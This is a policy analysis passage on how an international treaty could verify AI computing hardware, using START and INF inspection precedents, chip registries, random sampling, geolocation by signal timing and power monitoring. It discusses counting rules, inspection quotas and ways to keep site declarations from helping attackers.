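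Even a small error in counting chips at the factory would leave many unaccounted for. If the world makes about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, a 1 percent error is 260,000, more than a sixth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A treaty between the United States and China would also need Taiwan's cooperation, which Beijing might find hard to request. The INF Treaty does offer a precedent for involving third countries, because it let inspectors visit missile sites in host countries.

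With a registry, an inspector can check a huge campus without looking at every chip. A gigawatt campus might hold 720,000 GPUs, but if 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would probably discover it:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The same 300 checks would be enough for a campus ten times as large, but they would not reveal chips that the owner had never registered.

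Timing can confirm a chip's approximate location. If a chip answers a trusted server in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Signals in fiber travel 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. That might be precise enough to confirm that the chip hasn't left a country, but too imprecise to guide a missile. The method doesn't work for chips that are switched off.

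Satellite and power data help inspectors check the declared list. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for rough detection of large sites and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared ones by their heat. But power use is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle about 790, so an inspector who knew only a site's power use could easily misjudge its compute by half.

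START banned concealment that would stop satellites from checking compliance, but made an exception for normal cover at missile bases. A compute treaty would need a similar exception, since operators are now putting cages and nets over their equipment.

### What a chip count leaves out

Missiles are large and have one purpose. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, START inspectors used size criteria to confirm that a site held nothing undeclared, so they could ignore spaces too small for a missile. Inspectors looking for AI chips could not ignore such spaces, because a chip fits in a cupboard. Chips are also civilian products, and most owners have commercial secrets they would not want a foreign inspector to see.

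The owner can also use the same chips to run a chatbot and train a model on the same day. START simplified counting by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and a treaty could similarly give each type of chip a rating in H100-equivalents. The total would measure a country's computing capacity but not how the country was using it.

Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute through hardware and finds that the ones most useful for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Software has recognized AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy when the cloud provider cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who wants to deceive inspectors.

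Even at 95 percent accuracy, most alarms would be false if violations are rare. If 1 job in 100 breaks the rules, there would be about five false alarms for every real one. A treaty would probably also have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder than recognizing training in general.

Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a treaty could not rely on them for at least five years. The treaty's limit on operations would also need regular revision. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much effective compute after two years.

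### Which kind of protected compute is easiest to monitor?

| Form of protection | What outsiders can count | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fortified campus | The site, especially during excavation | Entry to the halls and readings from the power supply |
| Dispersed sites | Large sites, but only some small ones | Many visits, or a random sample |
| Mobile containers | Very little | Serial numbers and displays on request |
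| Satellites | Every satellite | A look at the chips before launch |
| Rebuild capacity | Prepared sites, but not spare chips | Sealed stores and a rule for counting spares |

A fortified campus is fairly easy to monitor because it has few entrances and its power supply is hard to hide. Inspectors could watch it from outside, much as they watched the missile plant at Votkinsk. The most likely dispute would be over empty underground halls that the owner could fill later. START required notice within five days after digging began for a new silo, and the same rule for data centers would give a worried rival an official explanation before it spotted the excavation by satellite.

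Dispersal mainly means that inspectors need more time to visit every site. With 20 visits a year, the INF Treaty's initial quota, they could visit each of five campuses four times a year, or each of fifty sites once every two and a half years. Training spread over many sites is also harder to detect than training on one campus.

Mobile containers are the hardest compute on land to verify. Verifying them would require something close to the START system, with home bases, identifiers and displays. Data centers in orbit are also mobile, but they are easy to count.

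Rebuild capacity raises the question of whether a treaty should count spares. START allowed each side up to 250 spare missiles for its mobile launchers. New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* argues that New START, the treaty's successor, set no limit on these spares. A compute treaty that ignored chips in storage would leave the same kind of gap, and a large one, because the owner could install them at a prepared site within months.

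START counted a new silo as holding a missile once workers had poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came sooner. A treaty could similarly count a prepared but empty data center at full capacity once its substation is connected. This would discourage a secret rush to exceed the limit, but each gigawatt an owner kept empty as a legitimate reserve would also use up a gigawatt of their allowance. The treaty could reasonably exclude transformers that have no site or chips to power.

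### Keeping the declaration from becoming a target list

Declaring the largest campuses would give an attacker very little, since researchers already find them in satellite pictures, and Iran chose its targets in the Gulf without any treaty declarations. A list of small military compute reserves would be much more useful to an attacker. So would detailed plans of any site, because a diagram showing which substation feeds which hall could help an attacker more than the address does.

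The parties to START exchanged coordinates and site diagrams but agreed not to publish them. This helped keep the information from terrorists and other countries, but still gave it to the rival most likely to use it. The two governments accepted that risk for silos, which satellites could see anyway. Owners of small compute sites should disclose less. They could declare a total for all their sites together and let inspectors verify it by sampling.

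Suppose a government moves 40 containers among 200 warehouses. Each day it sends the inspectors 200 encrypted entries, one for each warehouse, recording which serial numbers are inside. The inspectors pick 20 warehouses at random, and the government unlocks only those entries and opens the doors. If it has hidden extra containers in ten of the warehouses, the chance that a check finds at least one is:

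$$1 - \binom{190}{20} \bigg/ \binom{200}{20} \approx 66\%$$

Four such checks would find at least one about 99 percent of the time. Each check would reveal about four of the 40 declared containers, the same one-tenth share of launchers that a START request could cover. The government could move those containers the next day. The scheme works only if nothing moves between the choice of warehouses and the visit, so the doors would need seals or cameras. Inspectors would also need a way to visit suspicious buildings that are not on the list.

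Inspectors could confirm the total through delayed disclosure. After a month, the government would unlock all 200 entries for a past day, and the inspectors could check that they added up to 40 containers. The old list would not help an attacker aim as long as the government chose each new location at random. The attacker would still know about all 200 warehouses, as he would have known about every MX shelter, and could attack them all.

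Delay doesn't protect a fixed site. If a government has 50 small fixed sites and inspectors visit five at random each year, they will have seen about 17 of them after four years. The government could move the chips after each visit, which is practical for a reserve that draws a few megawatts. Larger sites will eventually become known, so the government would have to protect them in other ways.

In a crisis, START let either side declare an "operational dispersal" of its forces and suspend inspections, displays and most notices, with no time limit. Inspections were to resume four days after the other side heard that the dispersal was over. This was reasonable for missiles, which do nothing while dispersed. But data centers keep computing, and 65 days without inspections would be enough for a training run of median length. A compute treaty should limit any suspension to a few weeks and require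 sealed meters that keep recording each site's power use without transmitting anything, so that inspectors could read them after the crisis.
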